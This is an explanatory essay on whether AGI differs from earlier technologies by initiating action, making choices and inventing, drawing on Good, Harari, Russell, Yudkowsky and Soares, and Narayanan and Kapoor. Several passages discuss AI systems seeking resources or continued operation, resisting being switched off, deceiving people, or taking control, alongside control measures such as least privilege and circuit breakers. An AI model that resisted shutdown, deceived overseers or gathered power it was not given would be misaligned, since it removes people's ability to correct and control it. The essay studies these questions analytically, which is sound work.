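# How AGI differs from earlier technologies: initiating action, making choices and inventing

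## What AGI, tools and agents are, and how to compare technologies

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, from writing software to planning a budget. A narrow system is software or a machine built for one kind of task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins. Much of the debate about AGI rests on a comparison with older inventions. A printing press printed what its owner chose to print, and an atomic bomb did nothing until a government decided to use it. Many writers expect AGI to differ because it could start actions, choose between options and invent further technologies. Whether they are right depends partly on facts about AI and partly on what people mean by a few ambiguous words.

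### Definitions of AGI

The definitions disagree most about autonomy. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* leaves out autonomy and defines AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". A system that answered every question better than any expert but did nothing between questions would be AGI under the second definition but not under the charter's.

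Two papers from the Millennium Project, a think tank that studies the future, show a similar split. Glenn (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities*, describes AGI as a problem-solver "whose goals are set by humans". The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) describes it as an AI that can "learn, edit its code, and act autonomously". The two accounts differ less than these quotations suggest, because Glenn's AGI also starts its own searches for information, phones people to interview them and rewrites its own code. In both papers, only superintelligence, a later stage beyond human control, sets its own goals. So "autonomous" can mean that a system works without step-by-step guidance or that it sets its own goals, and people who use the word often don't say which.

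*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, lists eight existing definitions of AGI. One requires a system to formulate and pursue complex goals independently, another to automate nearly all of AI research, and a third to carry out new scientific research at the level of human experts. Each of these three makes initiative or invention part of what AGI means. For their own analysis, Sarma and colleagues chose a definition based on measurable task performance and left out the pursuit of goals.

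Other researchers define AGI differently. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares AI with the cognitive abilities of well-educated people and ignores economic value and physical skill. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27 percent on this measure and GPT-5 scored 57 percent. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) also requires the system to work autonomously on tasks that take hours, days or weeks.

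These differences affect whether a system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) tested the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It assessed the claim under five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the family based on performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic one gave no answer without data on how much labor AI had replaced. AI has advanced a good deal since then, but better models won't resolve the disagreement over what "AGI" means.

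The plain sense of AGI, which leaves open whether it is autonomous, is more useful for comparing it with older technologies. If autonomy is part of the definition, "AGI will act on its own" is true whatever companies build, so we learn nothing about the machines from it.

### A model, an agent and a service

A tool is something whose user decides its purpose and how to use it. "Agent" is harder to define. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven definitions from computer science. The broadest, from a 1995 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, including a thermostat. A stricter definition, from Yonadav Shavit and colleagues in 2023, excludes thermostats because it requires a system's actions to keep contributing to a goal over a long period, without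 anyone having specified its behavior in advance.

*Defining AI Agents*, a survey by Lassiter and Bent (2026), collects AI companies' own definitions of agents. OpenAI defines them as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". In practice, an AI agent is an AI model running in a loop. The model picks a step, carries it out through software or machines, receives the result and picks the next step.

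The model alone does much less than this. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between the model, the agent and the deployed service. The model generates outputs, the agent adds a mechanism for carrying out actions, and the deployed service adds infrastructure, permissions and people responsible for it. To see the difference, suppose the manager of a small firm wants to send a reminder to every customer whose invoice is more than thirty days overdue.

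Suppose she has only a language model. She pastes in her list of invoices, and the model returns nine names and nine polite emails. Then it stops, and no customer receives an email unless she sends it.

Now suppose she has an agent. The model runs inside a controller, ordinary software that passes it her request and a list of functions it may call, such as searching the invoice database and sending mail. The model first requests a search. The controller runs it and returns nine late invoices, one of them with no email address. In response, the model requests a search of the firm's old correspondence for the missing address, a step the manager never mentioned. The controller runs that search, the address turns up, and the nine emails go out. Before the loop ends, the model checks whether any have bounced. Sienicki and Sienicki summarize the cycle as assess, act, observe, reassess.

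What the agent can change depends on the service around it. If the firm gives it read-only access to the database, it can find a late invoice but cannot mark one as paid. If its mail account can save drafts but not send them, the same model in the same loop produces nine drafts awaiting the manager's approval. This is the difference between capability, what a system can do when someone sets it a task, and power, what its surroundings allow it to change. But permissions limit power imperfectly. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that read-only access removes only the direct route to harm, because a wrong list can still do damage if the manager trusts and acts on it.

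Nobody can therefore tell whether an AI is a tool or an agent by looking at the model. Kevin Feng and colleagues, whose work Lassiter and Bent review, argue that developers can set a system's autonomy independently of its capability. They grade autonomy by the user's role, which ranges from operating the system to merely observing it. A developer could, for example, give a mediocre model far broader permissions than a brilliant one.

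### Three grades for each property

The manager started all this by typing a request, but she could also have scheduled it for every Monday. Dias Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, observes that a request, event, command or schedule activates most current agents from outside, however elaborate the steps that follow. Starting an action that no person asked for at that moment is different, and it comes in degrees.

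Several researchers have built scales for such degrees. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, distinguish systems that run on demand, in sessions, continuously, or in a "self-organizing" way. Self-organizing systems decide for themselves when to act and what to do, a level the paper treats as speculative. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality separately to give each system a profile. This is the right approach for a comparison, since a system can score high on one property and low on another. But their four properties don't include invention, and both scales are designed for AI systems, so they are awkward to apply to a printing press. A coarser scale of three grades can also cover older machines.

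Initiation is starting an action that no person asked for at that moment. At grade 1, a machine only keeps running after a start signal, like a washing machine. At grade 2, it sets intermediate goals, as the agent did when it went looking for the missing address. At grade 3, it sets final goals. The invoice agent would reach this grade if it began renegotiating the firm's contracts with suppliers to pursue an aim nobody had given it. Dias Ferreira describes a borderline case in which an assistant watches over a person's work, messages and health all day. When a critical warning from a system at work arrives at the same time as family messages and a health alert, the assistant has to judge whether the warning deserves an interruption. No one asked for anything at that moment, but the user had given the assistant the general aim of looking after them, so it belongs at grade 2.

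Choice is selecting between courses of action, or between aims, where no person or fixed rule has settled the selection. Grade 1 is therefore the baseline, because a device that follows a fixed rule, such as a thermostat, has nothing left to select. At grade 2 a system chooses means, such as whether to email or telephone, or which archive to search. At grade 3 it chooses ends. If the manager never said whether she cares more about getting paid or about keeping her customers' goodwill, and the agent settles that question in how it writes, it has chosen an end, perhaps without anybody noticing. Language models follow rules, as all software does, but no one wrote down the rule that picks the telephone over email, and no one could easily work it out from the model beforehand. Formal tests of agency try to define the difference between choosing and following a fixed rule more exactly.

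Choosing ends and setting final goals are closely related, but a system can do one without the other. A town council might ask an AI system to decide whether a vacant lot should become a park or a clinic. The system would then choose between ends without having initiated anything.

Invention is producing a new method, design or device that works. At grade 1, a system searches a space of designs that people have laid out. For example, a program might try thousands of wing shapes by varying twenty measurements that an engineer has listed. At grade 2, a system finds a new method for a problem that people posed. Sienicki and Sienicki cite AlphaEvolve, which combined proposals from language models with evolutionary search and automatic testing to improve algorithms and some of the computing infrastructure used to train AI. They add that success on a supplied problem does not show that a system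 can identify important problems or design the right tests. At grade 3, the system also poses the problem.

### Three milestones on the scale

In an atomic bomb, a neutron splits a nucleus, which releases more neutrons, which split more nuclei, and the reaction is over in about a millionth of a second. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, uses the sequence of building blocks in a protein to predict the three-dimensional shape the protein folds into.

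| Technology | Initiation | Choice | Invention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printing press (hand-operated) | None: a worker pulls the bar for every sheet | None | None |
| Atomic bomb | Grade 1: the chain reaction runs on after the firing signal | Grade 1: a fuse fires at a preset height | None |
| AlphaFold | Grade 1: it computes a shape after a person submits a sequence | Grade 1: it applies the same trained computation to every protein | Grade 1 at most: it predicts natural shapes and designs nothing |

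Some of these entries are open to argument. A steam-powered press keeps running after someone opens the valve, so it would get a 1 for initiation. AlphaFold's entry for invention is generous, since a correct prediction about a natural protein is a discovery, and invention starts when a chemist uses it to design a drug.

The bomb and AlphaFold get the same grades for initiation and choice because the grades measure how much of the deciding people have left to the machine, and in both cases people kept nearly all of it. The bomb can destroy a city, and *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a classification by DeepMind researchers that puts AlphaFold at the highest level of performance, "Superhuman Narrow AI", but the grades don't measure danger or skill.

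An AGI that stayed at grade 1 for initiation and choice would be a much broader AlphaFold, extremely useful but inactive until someone used it. Even the modest form of the claim that AGI differs from earlier technologies requires it to reach grade 2 on all three properties: setting intermediate goals, choosing means and finding new methods. A single system would have to do all three across many fields, because special-purpose software can reach grade 2 on one property in one field, as a chess program does when it chooses means. The strong form of the claim, in which AGI is an independent actor in history, requires grade 3.

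The person who uses a tool decides both how to use it and for what purpose. A system that sets intermediate goals takes over some of the decisions about use, and one that sets final goals takes over the purpose too. Setting intermediate goals is enough to cause worry. Sienicki and Sienicki note that more resources or continued operation could help a system finish almost any task, so it might pursue them as intermediate goals even if a person gave it a harmless final goal.

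Writers hold four main views. Many, including the historian Yuval Noah Harari, argue that AGI would be a new kind of technology because it could act, choose and invent without waiting for people. Others answer that AI is a tool and will remain one under human control. Altman (2026) comes close to this view in *Our principles*, where he places AI in a line with steam engines and electricity as a technology that makes people more capable, although the charter of OpenAI, the company he runs, still defines AGI as highly autonomous. A third view is that earlier machines already acted, chose or invented in part. Sienicki and Sienicki lean towards this view. They find it hard to defend the claim that AI is fundamentally unlike every earlier technology, and they say what is new is the combination of abilities that engineers had previously built separately. The fourth view is that designers can separate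 the three properties and build non-agentic AI, which answers questions or makes predictions without pursuing aims in the world, so that people could have the inventions and still be the ones who initiate action.

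## The view that AGI is a new kind of technology

### Good's argument from invention

The best-known argument that AI would differ in kind from earlier technology concerns invention. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

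Good put this into three sentences and skipped some steps. A philosopher, Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled them in, and the full argument runs like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine can therefore design a better machine than any that people can design.
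4. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so it can design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine is a better designer again, so it too can design a machine better than itself, and so on.
6. If each machine does what it can do, machines will leave human intelligence far behind, and people will not need to invent anything more.

Nothing similar holds for a printing press, since a faster press is no better at designing presses.

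Premise 1 is stronger than the argument requires. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) rejects the idea of a single scale of intelligence, pointing out in *If We Succeed* that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. But a machine that was hopeless at poetry could still start the series if it designed AI systems better than anyone else. An AGI that only matched people, however, would not satisfy premise 1, so Chalmers needs a separate premise to get from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any human.

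Step 4 is the most doubtful. A better designer might produce the same machine sooner or more cheaply without producing a smarter one, and machine intelligence might have a ceiling. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, allowed for a ceiling but thought it "odds on" that none exists. He guessed there that the explosion would come in 1978. By 1965, Chalmers notes, he was predicting an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Both dates were wrong, but that doesn't affect the argument. The speed of the series is a separate question, which depends on whether each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

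Step 6 is also conditional. Chalmers lists what could stop a machine from doing what it can: a disaster such as nuclear war, a lack of inclination, or people who actively prevent it. Good had already considered inclination in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement and suggested letting it improve itself instead.

The argument requires very little initiative from the machine. In Good's 1962 version, people educate the machine, teach it how it is built and then ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Every round could begin with a person's request, so this version would hold even if AI never did anything unasked. It does require a machine that reaches grade 2 for invention, which means finding new methods for problems that people pose.

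Good also did not assume that people would lose control. His full sentence about the last invention, which Gizmodo reprints, ends with the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Chalmers's quotation, like many others, omits this condition. In a 1959 lecture, which Stafforini excerpts online, Good wrote that the explosion could lead to utopia or to human extermination, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people.

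### Harari's contrast with the press and the bomb

Yuval Noah Harari puts more emphasis on choice. In 2023 he called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" and added that a human decided to bomb Hiroshima (Fortune, 2023). By the time of *Nexus* (2024), his history of information networks, he had stopped calling AI a tool. In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the book, he says that the inventors of a press decide what to print and the inventors of a bomb decide which cities to bomb, whereas an AI starts to make those decisions itself.

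Harari soon added invention to the differences he described. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay on *Nexus*, he observes that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it. In The Singju Post's *We Can Split The Atom But Not Distinguish Truth*, a transcript of his conversation with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin, he says that people make all the decisions about how to use and develop a bomb. According to Keio University's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025), he told an audience in Japan that AI can decide what to bomb and can also invent weapons and strategies.

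At Davos in January 2026, Harari summarized this view by comparing AI to a knife. A person decides whether an ordinary knife cuts salad or kills someone. In the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he describes AI as a knife that makes this decision itself and as "a knife that can invent new kinds of knives".

Harari told Sorkin that a coffee machine that makes coffee when someone presses a button is an automatic machine, not AI, because it does what people programmed it to do. He said it would be AI if it had watched Sorkin for two weeks, predicted from his expression and the time of day that he would like an espresso, and had one ready when he walked up. It would "really" be AI if it had also invented a new drink, the "Bespresso", and made him some without being asked.

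The coffee machine initiates action, makes choices and invents, each at about grade 2. It acts without being asked at that moment, though within the general aim of serving coffee. It chooses a drink without following a rule that anyone wrote, and it comes up with a new recipe. The knife is a much stronger example, because a knife that decides whether to make lunch or commit murder is choosing its own goals, which is grade 3.

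Harari's main real example, social media, is closer to the coffee machine. In his account, companies set their recommendation algorithms to increase the time people spent on Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. The algorithms discovered that hatred, fear and greed kept people there, though nobody at the companies had instructed them to spread outrage. Harari also blames the algorithms for fragmenting American democracy. That is a large claim about causes, and his example doesn't need it, because the example only has to show that the algorithms found a harmful method their owners had not chosen.

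### Fixed objectives and grown systems

Russell attributes this to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine pursues it. This works for chess, where people can state the objective completely. Outside such games they almost always leave something out, and a more capable machine will pursue the incomplete objective more effectively. Russell compares the problem to stories about genies, in which the third wish always undoes the first two.

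In 1951 Alan Turing said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Russell thinks this could happen even if machines pursued only the objectives people had given them. A capable machine might act in advance to make sure it achieved its objective, including against anyone who might interfere. An older technology such as a truck can kill people if its brakes fail, but it does not steer around their attempts to stop it.

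Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want. Suppose a household robot estimates a 70 percent chance that its owner would value an action at +10 and a 30 percent chance that the owner would value it at −10. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10). If the robot first gives the owner a chance to switch it off, the owner will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, for a value of 0. This raises the average to 7 (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0). A robot that was certain of the +10 would gain nothing by waiting, and it would expect a worse result if it thought the owner might switch it off by mistake.

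This favorable result holds only if owners know what they want and act on it, and Russell concedes that people often don't. But he thinks the danger comes from one way of designing agents, so he can agree that AI is unlike a printing press or a bomb and still expect people to keep control of it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are much less hopeful. In Russell's account, people give a machine an objective, which it then pursues. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can do even that, because they grow AI systems rather than design them part by part. *Grown, Not Crafted*, the online companion to one of the book's chapters, grants that AIs are code running on computers but says they violate many assumptions people normally make about human inventions.

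A language model is "grown" in the sense that a training process produces its behavior, rather than a programmer writing it line by line. If a programmer writes ordinary software to find overdue invoices, they can point to the line that compares each date with today's. A language model has no such line. Training starts with billions of numbers set more or less at random. A program runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, repeating this an enormous number of times. Engineers write the training program but not the final numbers, and they cannot tell from those numbers why the model prefers one course of action to another. Developers therefore know what they rewarded in training, but they know much less about what the system will pursue in situations that training did not cover.

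Training a system by adjusting numbers differs from designing a bomb, whose designers could explain the purpose of every component, but it doesn't show that the system is an agent. Google DeepMind also trained AlphaFold this way, and AlphaFold does nothing until somebody submits a protein. Growing a system makes its behavior harder to predict and repair, but whether it acts on its own depends on what developers train it to do and what they connect it to.

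Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, complains in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025) that some people are spending heavily to persuade the public that AI is just a tool. He calls AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". The same caution applies here, because the word "creature" suggests that AI has a will. Unpredictability alone is not evidence of a will, since the weather is also hard to predict.

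### Is AI the first technology to make decisions?

Harari's claim that AI is the first technology to make decisions is false if taken literally. AI isn't the first agent either if thermostats count as agents, as they do under Russell's broad definition. Harari gives the example of bank AIs that decide who gets a loan, but software has long made or shaped decisions about people with very simple methods. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, systems that predict criminal risk, insurance risk or child maltreatment mostly use decades-old statistical techniques, usually regression, which adds up a small number of weighted factors. If a score that settles someone's case counts as a decision, simple formulas were making decisions long before modern AI. If it doesn't, a bank's use of AI to score applicants doesn't support Harari's claim.

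Harari's claim in *Nexus* is broader than his slogans. In the sixth chapter, according to SuperSummary, he says that computers in general, which date from the 1940s, can make decisions and generate ideas. Older machines also call the word "first" into question.

A note to Good's 1962 essay offers a way to repair the claim. He suggests that we tend to say a machine has made a judgment when its designers and programmers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. A large language model passes this test, while a thermostat does not, and neither does a regression formula, since anyone can read its weights. But Good expected machines that learned by reinforcement to pass too, and even a program that only plays Go can pass. No earlier machine, however, had this kind of judgment across many fields.

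A defensible version of this view would be that AI is the first technology in which a single system reaches grade 2 on all three properties across many fields and makes choices that pass Good's test. The thermostat and the loan formula are not counterexamples to this version, and people can check it against what AI systems do.

Harari sometimes makes his claim impossible to check. In the interview about *Nexus*, he says that a system is not AI if people can anticipate everything it will do. By that definition, AI is unpredictable whatever engineers achieve, just as AGI acts on its own if the definition of AGI includes autonomy.

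### Three claims that need different support

Writers who hold this view often move between three claims without saying so: that AI already starts actions, makes choices and invents; that AGI would do so; and that people cannot reliably control a technology that does. Harari moves from the present to the future in one sentence when he says that AI "starts" to decide which cities to bomb and "eventually" even decides which new AIs to develop. Later in the same interview he says that the AIs of the day "don't have general intelligence".

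Testing the claim about present systems requires records of both what they do and the instructions they were given, because an act that looks spontaneous may have been in the prompt. The records also need to cover what the people around the system did. For example, everyone Harari spoke to about Israel's use of AI in Gaza agreed that AI had become central to choosing targets and that humans did the shooting. They disagreed about whether people checked the AI's selections thoroughly or mostly followed them, and Harari said he was not sure whom to believe. The same software would in practice be choosing the targets if officers approved them with hardly a look, but only suggesting them if officers reviewed the evidence properly.

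Such records cannot show what AGI would be like. We would need an argument about what general ability involves, or about what companies will build. I. J. Good makes such an argument for invention. But general ability doesn't imply that a system will initiate action or make choices, since it could be excellent at everything and still wait for questions.

The better argument is that companies have a strong commercial reason to build AGI that acts, though this doesn't show that AGI has to act. Russell estimates that using general-purpose AI to raise everyone's living standard to a level that people in a developed country would consider respectable would increase world output almost tenfold, and that the extra income would be worth $13.5 quadrillion today. He expects the gain to come from AI that carries out whole projects, with software agents and robots replacing layers of specialists and contractors.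 A system that only answered questions would leave much of that work to people.

The claim about control needs the most support. At Davos, Harari supported it with the traditional story of Vortigern, a king of the Britons who hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries won, noticed that the country was rich and its people weak and disunited, and took it over. Harari said that leaders understand this risk with human mercenaries but not with AI.

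The mercenaries in the story, though, not only think for themselves but also want the country and are strong enough to take it. Employees also start actions, make choices and invent things, yet their company usually remains in control, partly because no employee can overpower everyone else. To show that AI would be different, one has to show that its aims would diverge from people's and that people could not stop it.

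Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity would lose control by default if anyone built superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). A Lawfare review of the book finds this thesis unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Evidence that AI is an agent does not settle any of these questions.

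Harari makes another argument about control when his interviewer asks about kill switches. He expects billions of "AI bureaucrats" in banks, hospitals, schools and armies. If people found after a few years that they had made a serious mistake, they could not shut those institutions down, just as they could not have stopped the Industrial Revolution. This is plausible, but the problem he describes is dependence. Societies could not simply switch off coal and oil either, though these fuels make no decisions. People could lose control of AI in the same way even if every system they installed was a tool.

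## The view that AI stays a tool under human control

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, do not expect people to lose control of AI as it becomes more capable. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, describes AI as a tool "that we can and should remain in control of". By "normal" they mean that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and the internet, which spread through most of the economy and changed it profoundly. They offer this view as a description of AI today, advice on how to treat it, and a prediction about the foreseeable future that depends partly on people following that advice.

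Their claim does not cover military AI, and they do not predict what will happen after the period they describe, in which AI is already far more advanced than it was in 2025.

### Why they expect diffusion to take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor divide progress into stages. Invention, as they use the word, is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as a code editor with a model built in. Diffusion is the spread of those products through the economy, while people learn to use them and organizations and laws adjust. (Their "invention" refers to methods for building AI, whoever comes up with them, so it is a different matter from whether a machine can invent things.)

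Their main historical case is electricity. For nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, electric dynamos had little effect on productivity statistics. Factory owners who electrified gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained people. They had to find out what worked by experimenting, industry by industry.

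AI products also have to learn from use, which can be slow. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, took only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in more realistic conditions and collect better data, but this took more than two decades because safety limited how much driving each round could include.

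Narayanan (2026) gave software engineering as a current example in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine learning conference in Seoul. He estimated that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing, delivering and maintaining it, and he said AI was not reducing that part. By his estimate, even if coding took no time, the whole job would go only one and a half times as fast.

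*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, objects that slow adoption is evidence about institutions, not about the technology they are adopting. This is right about the nature of AI, since an agent that spread slowly would still be an agent. The reply also disputes the evidence that adoption is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. According to the reply, a survey of adults probably misses the heaviest users and leaves out companies that build AI into their own software. The figures are also more than two years old.

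Slow diffusion offers little protection against deliberate harm. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), noting that an attacker does not have to wait for organizations to change. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agreed with them about jobs but thought the dangers of AI justified extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that their economic argument rests on diffusion, while their safety argument rests mostly on control, so one can consistently hold both of Thompson's opinions.

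### The comparison with the atomic bomb

In May 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AGI would not be a milestone in the way the atomic bomb was. The Manhattan Project's scientists knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded. The bomb soon helped bring a quick end to the Second World War and changed relations between the great powers. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AGI would have neither a clear moment of success nor such immediate effects. When OpenAI released o3, a model trained to search the web and use other tools while it reasoned, some commentators called it AGI and others saw only a marginal improvement. Even if everyone had agreed that it was AGI, companies would still have had to build products around it and learn to use them.

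Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that nobody will be able to name the day AGI arrives, because definitions of it differ so much. A government that planned to tighten its controls once AGI existed might therefore never know when to do so. They avoid this problem by proposing that most controls apply to the uses of AI. For example, a hospital's rules about who may prescribe a drug apply whether or not anybody calls the hospital's software AGI.

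The contrast between the nuclear bomb's immediate effects and AI's slower ones holds for productivity but not for weapons. The bomb changed the world quickly because a single government could use it without waiting for factories or schools to adapt. A government or criminal group could use AI in a cyberattack just as quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside military AI, the use most like the bomb.

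Harari's comparison of AI with the bomb was about who makes the decisions, and neither contrast rebuts that point. A technology could arrive unnoticed, spread slowly and still choose its own targets.

Kapoor and Narayanan add, in their reply to Thompson, that AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, a physical material that is very difficult to obtain and that inspectors and treaties can control. The main techniques for building AI are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect rival states to match the leading models within months. They conclude that governments should put more effort into resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, than into preventing others from getting powerful models.

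### Capability without power

The safety argument depends on the difference between capability and power. *AI as Normal Technology* divides the feared loss of control into two steps: greater capability gives AI systems more power, and that power then causes people to lose control of them. According to the essay, people who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to make powerful systems safe by giving them the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent the first step. A system's power comes from the accounts, money, machines and legal authority that people give it, and people can withhold these however capable it is.

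If the small firm's invoice agent can only save drafts, switching it to a much better model will improve the drafts but still won't let it send them. The manager could stay in control this way with nine drafts a week, but with nine hundred a day she would soon be clicking "send" without reading. Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this problem and think that when a system needs human approval for every action, the approval usually becomes a rubber stamp or the system loses out to a less safe competitor.

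They prefer controls that take up less of people's time, many of which engineers already use elsewhere. The firm could give the agent access only to the records it needs, a practice called least privilege in computer security. A circuit breaker could automatically stop the agent if it sent more than fifty emails in an hour. The firm could also make the agent's changes to the accounts reversible, or have a simpler, more reliable AI system check its work.

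Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organizations to test AI on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Such testing would not catch a system that behaved well until it had more power. They acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it too.

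The claim that people can withhold power from a system at any level of capability also assumes that the system cannot obtain power nobody gave it. A sufficiently capable system might find a security flaw in the firm's network or talk an employee into giving it a password. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this when they say AI will be much easier to control if it is not meaningfully more capable than people using AI, particularly if superhuman persuasion proves to be an unfounded worry. Their argument therefore needs a limit on capability, at least relative to people with AI tools.

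Narayanan and Kapoor make two predictions that would support such a limit: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says that the evidence is already refuting both. It cites an extrapolation by the Forecasting Research Institute in which language models match the best human forecasters by the middle of 2027, and a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, using personal information about its opponents, was more persuasive than human debaters most of the time. Both count against the predictions, but neither quite refutes them, because an extrapolation is not a result and winning a debate is easier than getting someone to act against their own interests.

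The reply also questions the comparison with people who use AI. After losing to a computer in 1997, the chess champion Garry Kasparov argued for many years that a person and a machine together would beat the strongest machine. According to the reply, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about chess but think few real tasks are like it, because speed of calculation matters less outside chess. If they are wrong, a person with AI could still match AI alone by doing whatever it recommended, but would not be in control in any useful sense.

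### Margaryan's argument about agency

Anoush Margaryan, a professor at Copenhagen Business School, also concludes that AI is a tool, but for a different reason. *AI is not an agent* (Margaryan, 2025) responds to Harari's statement on *The Daily Show* that AI is an agent and not a tool. She argues that an agent looks ahead (forethought), means to do what it does (intentionality), adjusts its conduct as it goes (self-reactiveness) and reflects on itself (self-reflexivity). Machines currently cannot do this, she says, so people use AI for their own purposes and should remain firmly in charge. She also rejects the idea of AI as a collaborator, because it treats people and machines as the same kind of thing.

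Margaryan doesn't say how to test a machine for these four features, and whether a machine has them depends on how strictly they are defined. The invoice agent looked for a missing address because it would need it later, and it checked whether any emails had bounced. It has a little forethought and self-reactiveness if these are just patterns of behavior, but it may have neither if they require conscious experience. The agent sends the same emails under either definition, so Margaryan's argument is more useful for deciding who deserves credit or blame than for predicting what a system will do.

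Her argument is also independent of Narayanan and Kapoor's. Employees have all four of her features and companies usually manage to control them, so someone could agree with Harari that AI is an agent and still expect people to keep control of it. Conversely, computer worms have no forethought or intentions, yet they have spread through networks and done billions of dollars of damage. Margaryan warns that people may become too dependent on AI even if it is only a tool.

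Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future. But their safety argument doesn't depend on that rejection, and most of the controls they recommend are for systems that take actions.

### Would competitors withhold power?

*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that competition will push people to give AI power even if they can withhold it. The leading AI companies are in a race, and a company that tolerates more errors may move faster. Concern for safety can even add to the pressure, because many people at these companies believe the only way to prevent a catastrophe is to build a safe superintelligence before anyone else builds a dangerous one. The reply adds that people have already given AI access to important decisions, citing the wide use of AI in the American armed forces and the Pentagon's request to use Anthropic's leading model for "all lawful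 purposes".

Governments may feel the same pressure. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the debate, predicts that the profit motive and rivalry between the United States and China will overcome many of the obstacles to diffusion. It cites *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress in which both countries set up special economic zones free of some of these obstacles.

This is the most serious objection to Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because it accepts the distinction between capability and power and still predicts a loss of control. They reply that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business, and cite self-driving cars as an example. Waymo, known for its caution, became the leader in safety and pulled ahead of the more aggressive Cruise, which lost its license. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit.

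They look to regulation where the market fails. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore much of the cost of accidents. Regulation can end such a race by making companies bear that cost. For accidents in a race between countries, they say nuclear power is a better comparison than nuclear weapons. A reactor accident mostly harms the country that neglected safety, and there was no arms race in nuclear power.

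The self-driving car example is persuasive for products whose failures are easy to see and trace. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves offer social media as a contrasting case. Researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, regulators acted slowly, and competition from TikTok pushed other companies to rely more on these algorithms. An AI system that screens job applicants is more like social media than a self-driving car, since people it wrongly rejects may never find out why.

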